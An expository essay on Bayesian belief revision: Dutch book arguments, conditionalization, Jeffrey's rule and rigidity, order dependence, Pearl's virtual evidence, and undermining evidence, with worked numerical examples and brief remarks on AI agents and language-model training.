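# Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity and Dutch books as constraints on how AI agents revise beliefs

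## What makes a set of beliefs coherent?

Bayesian epistemology is the part of philosophy that uses probability theory to study rational belief. Belief comes in degrees. Most people, for example, are surer that the sun will set tonight than of what they will have for dinner. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. Bayesians hold that a rational agent, human or artificial, must have credences that fit together at any one time, and must change them in the right way when evidence arrives. They agree much less about the second requirement than about the first, particularly when the evidence is doubtful, like a blurred photograph or a hedged report.

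Philosophers have defended both requirements using *Dutch books*. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose the agent money however things turn out. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on it in 1937. The origin of the name is uncertain. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, repeats a story about canny Dutch merchants of the 17th century but considers it speculative.

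### Credences as prices

Dutch book arguments treat a credence as a price. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow values a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise at 0.60, and is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price.

Credences are *coherent* if they obey the axioms of probability:

- No credence is negative.
- The credence in a tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", is 1.
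- If A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

It follows that the credences in A and in not-A add up to 1. The same holds for any *partition*, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. If a piece of cloth must be green, blue or violet, the credences in the three colours have to sum to 1.

The conditional credence in A given B, written P(A|B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B), provided P(B) is above zero. De Finetti explained this ratio, too, in terms of prices. Suppose an agent will pay c for a bet that pays 1 if A and B are both true, pays nothing if B is true and A is false, and refunds c if B is false. The agent could get the same payoffs by buying two tickets, one that pays 1 if A and B are both true and one that pays c if B is false. These cost P(A and B) and c × P(not-B). If the agent is to put one price on the same payoffs,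 c must equal P(A and B) + c × P(not-B), and solving for c gives the ratio.

### A book against incoherent credences

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A. The *bookie*, the imagined opponent who offers the bets, sells it one ticket that pays 1 if A is true and another that pays 1 if A is false. The agent pays 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 for the two tickets. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent gets back 1 and loses 0.10 whether or not A is true.

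| | If A is true | If A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on A, bought for 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Ticket on not-A, bought for 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Net result | −0.10 | −0.10 |

If the credences had been 0.4 and 0.5, the bookie would have bought both tickets from the agent for 0.90 and collected 1. He needs to know only the agent's prices, and nothing about A.

An agent that violates any one of the axioms can be made to lose money in a similar way. An agent with a negative credence will pay someone to take a ticket that can only cost it more later. An agent with credence 0.9 in a tautology will sell for 0.90 a ticket that is certain to pay 1. For the addition rule, Skyrms's *Coherence* uses the example of a bookmaker with incoherent prices on a horse race. The bookmaker values a contract that pays a pound of gold if Stewball wins at one ounce, and the same contract on Molly at one ounce,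 but a contract on "Stewball or Molly" at four. A customer buys the two separate contracts for two ounces, sells back the joint one for four, and is two ounces richer whichever horse wins, then repeats the trades.

The general result is the *Dutch book theorem*, which says that if a set of betting prices violates the axioms, a Dutch book can be made from bets at those prices. The theorem alone gives no reason to obey the axioms, because agents who obey them might be just as exposed. The argument also needs the converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. It says that if the prices obey the axioms, no Dutch book can be made from bets at those prices. Authors often leave the converse out, although its proof is short. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* derives it from expected values. When credences are coherent, the price of each ticket equals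 its expected payoff, so every bet has an expected gain of zero, and so does any finite collection of bets. A collection that lost in every possible case would have a negative expected gain, so no such collection exists.

Both theorems depend on what counts as a "sure" loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of "Nothing is both red and green all over", which is a necessary truth but not a tautology of propositional logic. An agent could therefore obey the axioms as listed above, bet against it, and be certain to lose. One can strengthen the second axiom to cover all necessary truths, or count a loss as sure only if a bookie could inflict it by a mechanical procedure. Kemeny and Lehman also allowed only finitely many bets, so the converse theorem holds only for a restricted set of bets.

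### What the argument takes for granted

Inferring an agent's credences from its betting prices requires several idealisations. One is that the agent values money linearly, so that a second dollar is worth as much to it as the first. Real agents often do not value money this way. For example, someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus may be willing to risk two on either of two bets but refuse to take both. But the Dutch book against an agent that violates the addition rule works only if an agent that accepts each bet separately must also accept them together.

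The agent must also be willing to either buy or sell a bet at its fair price. But a buyer pays now and may collect later, while a seller collects now and may pay later, and many people would rather hold the cash in the meantime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Brian Hedden with a deeper worry. An agent that treats 0.6 as the fair price for both sides of a bet on A is already treating its credence in not-A as 0.4, so the argument assumes part of what it was meant to prove.

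Finally, placing a bet must not change the agent's view of what the bet is about. Hájek imagines a man who is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife, who hates his betting on politics, is in a good mood. Once he bets on Labour, he becomes less confident about her mood, so his old price for a bet on it is wrong. Conditional bets have the same problem. You may think that if the CIA were spying on you, you would probably not find out. But a bet that you will find out, which is called off if there is no spying, looks excellent, because you will know about the spying by the time anyone can settle the bet.

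Skyrms answers the complaints about money by measuring payoffs in utility, meaning value to the agent, so that the payoffs of two bets add up by definition. He compares the failure of cash bets to add up with the fact that a quart of water mixed with a quart of alcohol does not make two quarts of fluid, which nobody takes as a counterexample to arithmetic. The reply works, but Hájek points out that utility is usually defined through a theorem on which any agent with suitably orderly preferences already counts as having coherent credences, so the Dutch book argument adds little. Skyrms more or less accepts this, and thinks a serious critic of Dutch books has to challenge utility theory as well.

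The second axiom also assumes a lot about the agent's powers of reasoning, because it requires full confidence in every tautology, however complicated. An agent that does not know whether a complicated formula is a logical truth or a logical falsehood might sensibly give it a probability of 0.5, and a bookie could in principle exploit that. Defenders reply that the axioms describe an ideal agent. That is fair, but it means that a limited agent may be incoherent because it lacks computing power rather than because it is careless with evidence.

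### What is wrong with a sure loss?

The Dutch book argument would be weak if it were a warning about losing money. No bookie has a list of other people's credences and the power to make them bet, and an agent that sees a Dutch book coming can decline the bets. If a bookie mistakenly took the wrong side of each bet, the incoherent agent would make a sure profit.

Ramsey seems to have objected to the inconsistency itself more than to the loss of money. He wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he thought absurd, and only then mentioned the cunning bettor. Skyrms reads the bettor as a "dramatic device" and the sure loss as a symptom of the agent putting two values on one thing. In the example above, tickets on A and on not-A together guarantee a payment of 1. The agent is at fault, even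 if nobody exploits it, because it values that payment at 1.10 when it comes as two tickets and at 1 when it comes as cash.

This reading does not depend on there being any bookies, but it fits some violations better than others. Someone who is only 0.9 confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, having never heard that it was proved, breaks the stronger version of the second axiom but does not obviously give anything two values. Christensen, in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), doubts that the fault lies in valuation. He argues that if a being with beliefs but no preferences were more confident in P than in "P or Q", something would be wrong with its beliefs, even though it values nothing and so cannot value anything inconsistently. He proposes that credences *sanction* certain odds as fair, whether or not the agent would bet at them, and that credences that sanction a losing set of odds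 are defective because they do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that credences sanction bets only in combination with preferences, so the defect might still lie in the combination.

The inconsistency reading is the better of the two in that it holds even though bookies are rare. But it supports only the conditional claim that if an agent uses its credences to value options in the standard way, incoherent credences will lead it to value some options inconsistently. The theorems do not settle whether every agent ought to use its credences that way.

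### Why coherence does not tell an agent how to learn

Everything so far concerns credences held at a single time. The standard rule for changing them is *conditionalization*. When an agent becomes certain of E, and of nothing stronger, its new credence in any proposition X should be its old credence in X given E:

P_new(X) = P_old(X|E), provided P_old(E) > 0.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 that it is snowing, and credence 0.3 that both it is snowing and the train is late. Its credence that the train is late, given snow, is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The agent then looks out of the window, becomes certain that it is snowing, and learns nothing else. By conditionalization, the agent should now have credence 0.75 that the train is late.

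Suppose it adopts 0.2 instead. Its new credences are 1 for snow, 0.2 for a late train and 0.8 for a punctual one. Both the old and new credences obey the axioms, so by the converse theorem no bookie can make a Dutch book out of bets at the old prices alone or at the new prices alone. The axioms constrain credences held at the same time, but not the move from one set to the next. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Ian Hacking was the first to point this out, in 1967. The philosopher Henry Kyburg later used it to criticize the whole approach, on which, he wrote, "the history of an individual's beliefs is irrelevant to their rationality".

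De Finetti's argument about conditional bets determines what the agent should pay now for a bet on a late train that is called off unless it is snowing, but not what the agent should pay for an ordinary bet on a late train after seeing the snow. Hacking concluded that no argument from coherence could derive the second price from the first. David Lewis then found one, using a *diachronic* Dutch book, in which the agent makes some bets before changing its beliefs and some after.

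### Evidence that leaves no certainty behind

Even if conditionalization is the right rule, it applies only when the agent becomes certain of something, which often doesn't happen. Skyrms recalls an example from the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. The glance might raise the observer's credence that the cloth is green from 0.3 to 0.7, and lower the credences in blue and violet to match. The glance is *uncertain evidence*, meaning an experience or message that changes the agent's credence in a proposition without making the agent certain of it. Ramsey may have noticed the problem, since he wrote that observation changes "(in degree at least)" one's opinion about the fact observed, but he did not pursue it.

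The rule needs a proposition E to condition on, and there is no obvious candidate here. If the observer treated "the cloth is green" as learned, it could not take the judgement back after seeing the cloth in daylight while keeping to the rule, because conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1. Alternatively, the observer could condition on something it *is* sure of, such as the fact that its credence in green is now 0.7. Skyrms discusses this approach, which requires the observer to have had credences beforehand about what its own credences would become. To give the intended result, it also requires that the news about its credence in green bear on other matters only through the colour of the cloth. Jeffrey proposed doing without the certainty and using the new credences in green, blue and violet as the input to a more general rule.

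## How does Jeffrey conditioning handle uncertain evidence?

Suppose a shopkeeper looks at the cloth by candlelight. Her credences were 0.30 for green, 0.30 for blue and 0.40 for violet, and after the glance they are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. She also wants to know whether the cloth will sell tomorrow. She thinks a sale has probability 0.4 if the cloth is green, 0.4 if it is blue and 0.8 if it is violet. The glance taught her nothing about her customers, so she has no reason to change those three figures. Her old credence in a sale was their average, weighted by her old credences in the colours:

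0.30 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.56

Her new credence is the same average with the new weights:

0.70 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42

*Jeffrey conditioning* lets an agent update its beliefs without becoming certain of any cell in a partition. The agent keeps its old credences conditional on each cell and averages them, using its new credences in the cells as the weights.

### Where the rule comes from

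Call the cells of the partition E1, E2, …, En, and suppose that the agent's old credence in each was above zero. Let H be any proposition. The new credences must obey the axioms, just as the old ones did, and the law of total probability follows from the axioms:

P_new(H) = P_new(H|E1) × P_new(E1) + … + P_new(H|En) × P_new(En)

This equation holds whatever the agent has learned. The assumption that does the work is *rigidity*, the condition that credences conditional on each cell stay the same through the update:

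P_new(H|Ei) = P_old(H|Ei), for every H and every cell Ei

Putting the old conditional credences in place of the new ones gives Jeffrey's rule:

P_new(H) = P_old(H|E1) × P_new(E1) + … + P_old(H|En) × P_new(En)

The derivation also works in reverse, from the rule to rigidity. When the rule is applied to the proposition "H and E1", every term but the first is zero, because "H and E1" is impossible in any other cell. This leaves P_new(H and E1) = P_old(H|E1) × P_new(E1), and dividing by P_new(E1) gives rigidity for that cell. So rigidity is both necessary and sufficient for the rule. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey invites readers to check this result on the back of an envelope.

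Conditionalization is the special case in which one cell, E, gets credence 1 and the others get 0, so the sum reduces to P_new(H) = P_old(H|E). Jeffrey points out that conditionalization therefore depends on rigidity too. The agent in the last section had a credence of 0.75 in a late train given snow. If it sees the snow and at the same moment loses confidence in the railway's snowploughs, its new credence in a late train should not be 0.75, even though snow is the strongest proposition it has become certain of.

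Jeffrey did not think either rule is always right. Coherence alone justifies the rule when rigidity holds, and nothing justifies it otherwise. Bradley (2005) argues in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* that rigidity can fail when a change in one belief gives grounds for changing a conditional belief. Others had shown that, among all credences with the required values on the partition, the rule yields those closest to the old ones on several measures of closeness. Jeffrey found this interesting but did not count it as a justification. He took it to show that the measures were good.

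The rule needs a partition and a new credence for each cell, but it provides neither. In an example Jeffrey borrows from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, you are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare, and you know the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. You start at about 0.5 for each, and as soon as you hear the voice you are 0.9 sure that it is Gielgud. Definite features of the sound made you think so, but you could not describe them in a sentence or recognise that sentence if someone else wrote it. Jeffrey thinks most recognition of faces, handwriting and food is like this, and that it is not irrational. He writes that the senses "are not telegraph lines" that deliver observation sentences to condition on.

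Your credence that the reader loved Vivien Leigh might be 0.9 if he is Olivier and 0.1 if he is Gielgud. The voice gives you no reason to revise either conditional credence, so your overall credence that he loved her drops from 0.5 to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

When there are finitely many possibilities, the agent can always satisfy rigidity by using the finest partition, in which each cell settles every question. Given such a cell, H has the same credence, 1 or 0, before and after the update. But then the agent has to supply a new credence for every possibility separately, which Jeffrey describes as starting over from scratch. The rule saves work only if the agent can find a coarse partition, such as Olivier and Gielgud, that captures everything the experience bears on directly.

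### Two updates in different orders

Under Jeffrey's rule, unlike conditionalization, the order in which an agent receives evidence can affect its final credences. Let A be the proposition that the river will flood this week and B the proposition that the bridge will close. An agent gives 30% credence to both A and B, 20% to B without A, 20% to A without B, and 30% to neither. One piece of uncertain evidence moves its credence in B to 60%, and a second then moves its credence in A to 60%. The second shift also raises its credence in B to about 62%, whereas making the same two shifts in the reverse order would leave B at 60%.

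| | A and B | B only | A only | Neither | P(A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| After setting P(B) to 60% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 24% | 52% | 60% |
| After setting P(A) to 60% | 41.5% | 20% | 18.5% | 20% | 60% | 61.5% |

To raise B from 50% to 60%, the agent multiplies both cells in which B is true by 60/50 and both cells in which it is false by 40/50. This keeps the proportions within each group fixed, as rigidity requires. Floods and bridge closures tend to go together, so A rises to 52%. To raise A to 60%, the agent then multiplies the two A cells by 60/52 and the other two by 40/48, which raises B to about 61.5%. If the agent makes the same two updates in the reverse order, B ends at exactly 60% and A at about 61.5%, so its final beliefs depend on the order of the updates.

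*Virtual evidence* avoids this by expressing uncertain evidence as a likelihood ratio, which the agent multiplies by its current odds. Jeffrey's rule instead takes a new credence for the agent to adopt. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced virtual evidence for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. He added a node to the network to represent the vague signal, then conditioned on that node in the ordinary way. If the signal is one and a half times as likely when the bridge will close as when it will not, the ratio is 3:2 in favour of B. The agent needs no other description of the signal.

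Suppose the agent receives virtual evidence of 3:2 for B and then 3:2 for A. It multiplies each cell by 3 or 2 for B, and again by 3 or 2 for A:

- A and B: 30 × 3 × 3 = 270
- B only: 20 × 3 × 2 = 120
- A only: 20 × 2 × 3 = 120
- Neither: 30 × 2 × 2 = 120

Dividing by the total, 630, gives about 43%, 19%, 19% and 19%. The order makes no difference, because each cell gets the same two multipliers either way.

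Virtual evidence also satisfies rigidity, because the agent multiplies all the probabilities inside a cell of the partition by the same number, which keeps their proportions the same. In this example, Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence agree on the first step, since a ratio of 3:2 takes B from 50% to exactly 60%. They differ on the second step, where A starts at 52% and a ratio of 3:2 would take it to 61.9%. To stop at 60%, the agent has to treat the evidence for A as weaker, at about 1.38:1.

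### Is order dependence a fault?

Order dependence would be a problem if the evidence were the same in both orders, since a detective who hears two witnesses should not reach a different verdict because the second spoke first. In the calculation above, the evidence was not the same. The evidence about A multiplied the odds on A by 1.5 when it came first and by 1.38 when it came second. This multiplier is called the *Bayes factor*. *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (Wagner 2002) builds on Hartry Field's earlier reformulation of Jeffrey's rule and argues that order dependence has caused "much unjustified concern". On Wagner's account, two agents learn the same thing when their Bayes factors are the same, even if they end with different posterior credences. If the Bayes factors stay fixed, the order of the updates does not matter.

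Liu, Sekatski and Scarani (2026) write in *Quantum Belief Characterization* that soft evidence in Jeffrey's sense is not objective data and has meaning only relative to what the agent currently believes. For example, an instruction to move to 60% confidence requires a large change from someone at 10% but no change from someone already at 60%.

Jeffrey's own remedy used *relevance quotients*, meaning the new credence in each cell divided by the old one. Wagner (2022), in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"*, found a subtle error in Jeffrey's account of when this works. Quotients can produce incoherent credences. In the flood example, raising B from 50% to 60% uses the quotients 1.2 and 0.8. Applying the same quotients to A after that update would give A a credence of 0.52 × 1.2 = 0.624 and not-A a credence of 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.384, which add up to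 1.008 instead of 1. Bayes factors avoid this because they fix only the ratio of the two multipliers, so the agent can rescale afterwards.

Wagner's diagnosis seems right, but order dependence can still arise in practice, because sometimes a report gives the posterior the agent should adopt. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, cites a design for multi-agent systems in which one agent must replace its belief about a shared variable with the belief of the agent reporting to it. The last report then takes precedence, as the designers intended, and if two reports concern the same partition, the second completely replaces the first. An agent might also treat "60% for A and 60% for B" as two conditions to satisfy together. It can then alternate between the two updates until both hold, which leads to about 40.7%, 19.3%, 19.3% and 20.7% whichever update it starts with.

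Jacobs also suggests that order dependence might be desirable in a model of human thought, since people are sensitive to order. He compares "Alice is pregnant; Bob visits Alice" with the same two sentences reversed. This may be a reason to use Jeffrey's rule in psychology, but it doesn't support the claim that people ought to reason this way. The example is also not clearly one of uncertain evidence, because readers can infer from the order of the sentences which event came first.

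Multiplying Bayes factors risks double counting. Someone who looks at the cloth ten times in the same candlelight, and multiplies by 3:2 in favor of green each time, will reach a combined ratio of about 58:1 without having learned much after the first look. The ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the truth. Their order then doesn't matter to a rational receiver, but *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a law to language models under which the later of two messages counts for more.

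Order can also matter when developers train a language model in stages. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, treat a model's probabilities for its possible answers as a prior and a batch of human comparisons between answers as evidence. Under Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common training method, ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on the comparisons, then rescales, so two batches give the same result in either order. Under Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF), each answer's factor depends on how well it does against answers drawn from the trained model, and the order of two batches can change the result. Holliday and colleagues conclude that DPO is a generalised form of Bayesian updating and NLHF is not. Their analysis deliberately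 leaves out how a real model generalises from one answer to similar ones, so DPO might still depend on order in practice.

### What does "80% sure" mean?

The difference between a posterior and a likelihood ratio matters most when someone reports uncertain evidence in ordinary words. In Jacobs's example, 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. Someone reads a test result in the dark and is 80% sure it was positive. How likely is it that the person tested has the disease?

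If the result were certainly positive, the probability of disease would be 15.4%, and if it were certainly negative, 0.1%. On Jeffrey's rule, the 80% is the new credence in a positive result, so the probability of disease is 0.8 × 15.4% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or about 12%. On Pearl's rule, the 80% and 20% form a likelihood ratio of 4:1. The disease is rare, so before the reading a positive result had a probability of only 5.85%. Multiplying the odds of a positive result by four raises its probability to 19.9%, which makes the probability of disease about 3%.

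| | Before the reading | "80% sure" as a new credence (Jeffrey) | "80% sure" as a ratio of 4:1 (Pearl) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test was positive | 5.85% | 80% | 19.9% |
| Patient has the disease | 1% | 12.3% | 3.1% |

Both calculations are correct, but the two readings of the sentence differ on how strong the evidence from the glimpse was. Dividing the new odds by the old odds converts Jeffrey's input into Pearl's. Moving from 5.85% to 80% takes a ratio of about 64:1, compared with 4:1 on Pearl's reading.

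Pearl's update uses one normalising constant for both possible results, as *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* (2025) notes, while Jeffrey's update normalises the positive and negative cases separately. Jeffrey's update therefore discards the information that positive results are rare and uses the 80% instead.

Jacobs proposes using Jeffrey's rule for *correction*, when the agent adjusts to a surprising new state of affairs, and Pearl's for *improvement*, when it factors in further information, though he admits that this remains vague. A more useful test is whether the speaker's figure already takes the background information into account. If a nurse has allowed for the rarity of positive results and is still 80% sure, the listener should adopt the 80%, because treating it as a ratio would count the rarity twice. If she means only that the reading is four times as likely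 on a positive result as on a negative one, the listener should multiply the prior odds by four, because adopting the 80% would leave the rarity out. The computer scientists Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche, whom Jacobs quotes, make the same division. Jeffrey's input depends on both the strength of the evidence and the agent's prior beliefs, whereas Pearl's depends only on the strength of the evidence.

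The report "I am 50% sure" that a test was positive can be read in two ways. If it gives a likelihood ratio, the ratio is 1:1 and the agent's credences stay the same. If it gives a new credence, the agent's credence in a positive result rises from 5.85% to 50%, and Jeffrey's rule raises its credence in the disease from 1% to 7.7%. Under Jeffrey's rule, a report leaves the agent's credences unchanged if it gives 5.85%, the credence the agent already had in a positive result.

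### What each rule improves

Repeated tests pull the two rules further apart. Jacobs and Stein (2023), in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*, consider a disease with a prevalence of 5% and a test that is right for 90% of people who have it and 95% of people who do not. A person takes the test three times and gets two positive results and one negative. Jacobs and Stein wrote three short programs for the probability that this person is ill, and got three answers:

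- Updating on each result in turn gives 64%. This is Pearl's rule with three pieces of certain evidence, and so is ordinary conditionalization.
- Jeffrey's rule, with new credences of two thirds for a positive result and one third for a negative one, gives 33%.
- A single update by Pearl's rule, with two thirds and one third as the likelihoods, gives 9%.

If the person took 3,000 tests and 2,000 were positive, the first answer would approach 100%. The other two would not change, because those programs use only the proportions. For one patient with three independent tests, 64% is therefore the right answer. Jacobs and Stein suggest that the choice between the rules depends on whether one is learning about an individual or a population.

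In *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, Jacobs (2021) gives a mathematical account of what each rule achieves. Both start from an agent that has credences about a hidden state, such as the disease, and uses them to predict something observable, such as a test result. In Pearl's rule the evidence assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each possible observation. The average of these numbers, weighted by the agent's predictions, is the *validity* of the evidence, and updating by Pearl's rule never lowers it. In Jeffrey's rule the evidence is a probability distribution over the observations. The rule never increases the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the predictions from that distribution, which is:

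D = sum over observations y of observed(y) × ln(observed(y) / predicted(y))

D is zero when the predictions match the observed distribution and positive otherwise. In the example of the three tests, the agent at first expects 9.25% of results to be positive, but two thirds are, so D is 0.98. After Jeffrey's update, the agent gives the disease a probability of 33% and expects 32.7% of further results to be positive, which lowers D to 0.24.

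Jacobs's proof for Jeffrey's rule relied on what he called a "mathematical bazooka" from linear analysis, and he asked whether there was an easier one. Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, found one by noticing that Jeffrey's rule is a step of expectation-maximization, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities. Their argument has three steps:

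1. The fall in D equals the rise in the average log-likelihood of the observations, so it is enough to show that the likelihood does not go down.
2. The change in log-likelihood splits into two parts. One is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are never negative.
3. The other part is as large as possible exactly when the new credences are the ones that Jeffrey's rule gives. Leaving the old credences alone would make this part zero, so its maximum cannot be below zero.

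Despite the paper's title, one update does not usually bring D to its minimum. Pinzón and Palamidessi describe repeating the update with the same observed frequencies until it converges. In the example, it would converge to a disease prevalence of about 73%, because two thirds of tests come out positive at that prevalence. Repeating the update makes sense if the frequencies come from a large population whose prevalence is unknown, but not if they come from three tests on one patient whose prior risk is known to be 5%.

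Jacobs constructs a case in which, given the same numbers as evidence, Jeffrey's rule slightly lowers validity (from 0.3107 to 0.3102) and Pearl's fails to reduce divergence. The results also depend on how error is measured. He found an example in which both rules make the predictions worse when judged by total variation, another common measure of the distance between distributions. These theorems describe the two rules but don't show that a rational agent must use either, because an agent would first need a reason to care about that particular measure of error.

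### Trust in the observation

Both rules use their numbers as given, but an agent might also want to know how far to trust them. Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, uses *confidence* for the amount of trust that a learner places in an incoming observation, and argues that people easily mistake it for probability. A learner with no confidence in an observation ignores it, while one with full confidence incorporates it completely and irreversibly. For a confidence α between these extremes, a simple method is to set the new credences to (1 − α) times the old ones plus α times those that a full update would give.

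High confidence in an observation leads to a high credence that it is true, but you can also end up with a high credence after a low-confidence observation. This happens when an untrustworthy source tells you something you already believed.

On this account, Jeffrey's rule is a *full-confidence* update, which Richardson admits people find counter-intuitive. The shopkeeper accepts the 0.7 for green without reservation, so her old credence of 0.3 does not affect the new one, and a second update with the same figures would change nothing. The rule looks like a cautious version of conditionalization because she stops at 0.7 instead of going to 1. If she half-trusted the glance, with α at 0.5, she would end at 0.5 for green. Here α measures how seriously she takes the glance, separately from the 0.7 it indicates for green.

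The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity from noisy sensors, keeps these separate. It moves its estimate towards each new reading by a fraction K, the *Kalman gain*. If the readings have independent noise, the best K is the variance of the current estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the sensor's. For example, if the current estimate is 20 degrees with a variance of 4, and a sensor with a variance of 12 reads 26 degrees, K is 4 / 16 = 0.25 and the new estimate is 21.5 degrees. In training a neural network, the number of times the network sees an example plays a similar role. One pass makes the desired answer a little more probable, and endless repetition would make it certain. Duplicates in a dataset therefore add trust, possibly unintended, in the repeated example.

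Partial trust can make the order of updates matter again. Moving part of the way towards A and then part of the way towards B generally gives a different result from the reverse, unless the agent regards A and B as independent. Richardson shows that order does not matter if confidence is an exponent on the likelihoods, so that trusting a 3:2 signal twice as much turns it into 9:4. The learner can undo these updates if its confidence is finite. Richardson also proves that, as long as no likelihood is zero, they are exactly the Bayesian ones. Jeffrey's rule is not among them, because raising the confidence of a Bayesian update without limit drives some credences to zero, whereas a fully trusted Jeffrey update can leave a credence at 0.7.

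Richardson leaves open how an agent should decide how much confidence to place in its evidence. The designer of a Kalman filter can base that confidence on how noisy the sensor is known to be. But Richardson also gives the example of a classifier that screens job applications, whose designers want to make hiring less discriminatory. They should place little confidence in records of past hiring decisions, even if the records are perfectly accurate, because they do not want those decisions to guide new ones.

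## When does the rigidity condition fail?

Jeffrey's rule gives the right answer only if rigidity holds, meaning that credences conditional on each cell of the partition stay the same through the update. Rigidity was easy to accept in the shopkeeper's case, because she learns nothing about her customers' tastes by glancing at some cloth. But an experience often also changes what the agent's credences conditional on a cell should be. The rule then gives the wrong credences, and the error doesn't show because they still obey the probability axioms.

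### Evidence that a later discovery undermines

Suppose you see a jelly bean that looks red, and then learn that the lamp above it gives red light, which would make a white bean look red too. You should become less sure that the bean is red. The news about the lamp is an *underminer*. It removes the support that the bean's look gave your belief, without being evidence for any other colour. The lamp had no bearing on the bean's colour before you saw the bean, and it matters now only because your belief rests on how the bean looked.

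An agent that uses Jeffrey's rule on the partition "red" and "not red" cannot respond in this way. Let R be the proposition that the bean is red and L the proposition that the light is red.

1. Before the glance, R and L are independent, so P_old(L|R) and P_old(L|not-R) both equal P_old(L).
2. By rigidity, P_new(L|R) = P_old(L|R) and P_new(L|not-R) = P_old(L|not-R), so both of the new conditional credences also equal P_old(L).
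3. L is therefore just as probable if the bean is red as if it is not, which means that R and L are still independent and P_new(R|L) = P_new(R).

Learning about the lamp afterwards will not change your credence that the bean is red, however sure the glance made you. Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, notes that Jeffrey conditioning also blocks the opposite effect. Learning that you had taken a drug that sharpens colour vision should make you surer that the bean is red, but an agent that starts out treating the drug and the colour as independent will not become surer.

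Jonathan Weisberg concluded that Jeffrey's rule conflicts with *holism*, the view that the effect of an experience on one belief depends on the agent's other beliefs. How much this matters depends on how common underminers are, and Konek, in *The Art of Learning*, thinks that nearly every experience creates some. Any proposition that implies your senses were unreliable at the time counts as one. In his example, you have been reading for an hour while leaning on your left elbow, which has nothing to do with your risk of a heart attack. Your left arm starts to tingle and you panic. A stranger then points out how you have been sitting, and your fear subsides because a pinched nerve would explain the tingling. If you had updated on "I am having a heart attack" by Jeffrey's rule, the stranger's remark could not have calmed you.

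David Christensen objects instead that Jeffrey's rule does not explain the new credences it takes as inputs, even though these already depend on background beliefs. A tingling arm, for example, alarms people who know the warning signs of a heart attack and believe they have been sitting normally. Jeffrey was content with this because he thought that people learn to turn perceptions into sensible credences in laboratories and professional training, and that a general theory of rationality had little to add. Christensen replied that this leaves an important part of justification outside the theory.

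### Can a finer partition solve the problem?

Jeffrey never meant his rule for cases where rigidity fails, so he could accept Weisberg's example. But if Konek is right about how common underminers are, the rule would hardly ever apply.

Miller replies that a single experience usually changes an agent's credence in many propositions, and that the agent should update on a partition fine enough to reflect all of these changes. The update is then rigid with respect to the cells of that partition, but need not be rigid with respect to each proposition the experience affected. Suppose you know that the bean is either red or white, have 50% credence in each colour, and have 20% credence that the light is red. The table compares a Jeffrey update on the bean's colour alone with one on the four combinations of colour and light.

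| | At the start | After updating on colour alone | After updating on colour and light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bean, red light | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| Red bean, ordinary light | 40% | 64% | 64% |
| White bean, red light | 10% | 4% | 16% |
| White bean, ordinary light | 40% | 16% | 4% |
| Bean is red | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Bean is red, given red light | 50% | 80% | 50% |

Both updates raise your credence in a red bean to 80%. If you then learn that the light is red, your credence stays at 80% after the update on colour alone but returns to 50% after the finer one. Returning to 50% is sensible because everything looks red in red light. The finer update also raises your credence in red light from 20% to 32%, since a red lamp is one explanation of what you saw.

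Someone who uses only ordinary conditionalization cannot give this reply. Once their credence in R is 1, every other proposition with a positive credence is independent of R, so nothing they learn later can undermine it. Miller's solution therefore works only if the evidence leaves some doubt about R.

*Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) replies more modestly that Weisberg assumes rigidity for every proposition the agent has a view about, whereas an agent could apply Jeffrey's rule to selected propositions. Seeing the bean may not change your credence that it tastes of cherry given that it is red. You can then use the rule for the flavour and some other method for the lamp. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that undermining is a problem for Jeffrey's rule.

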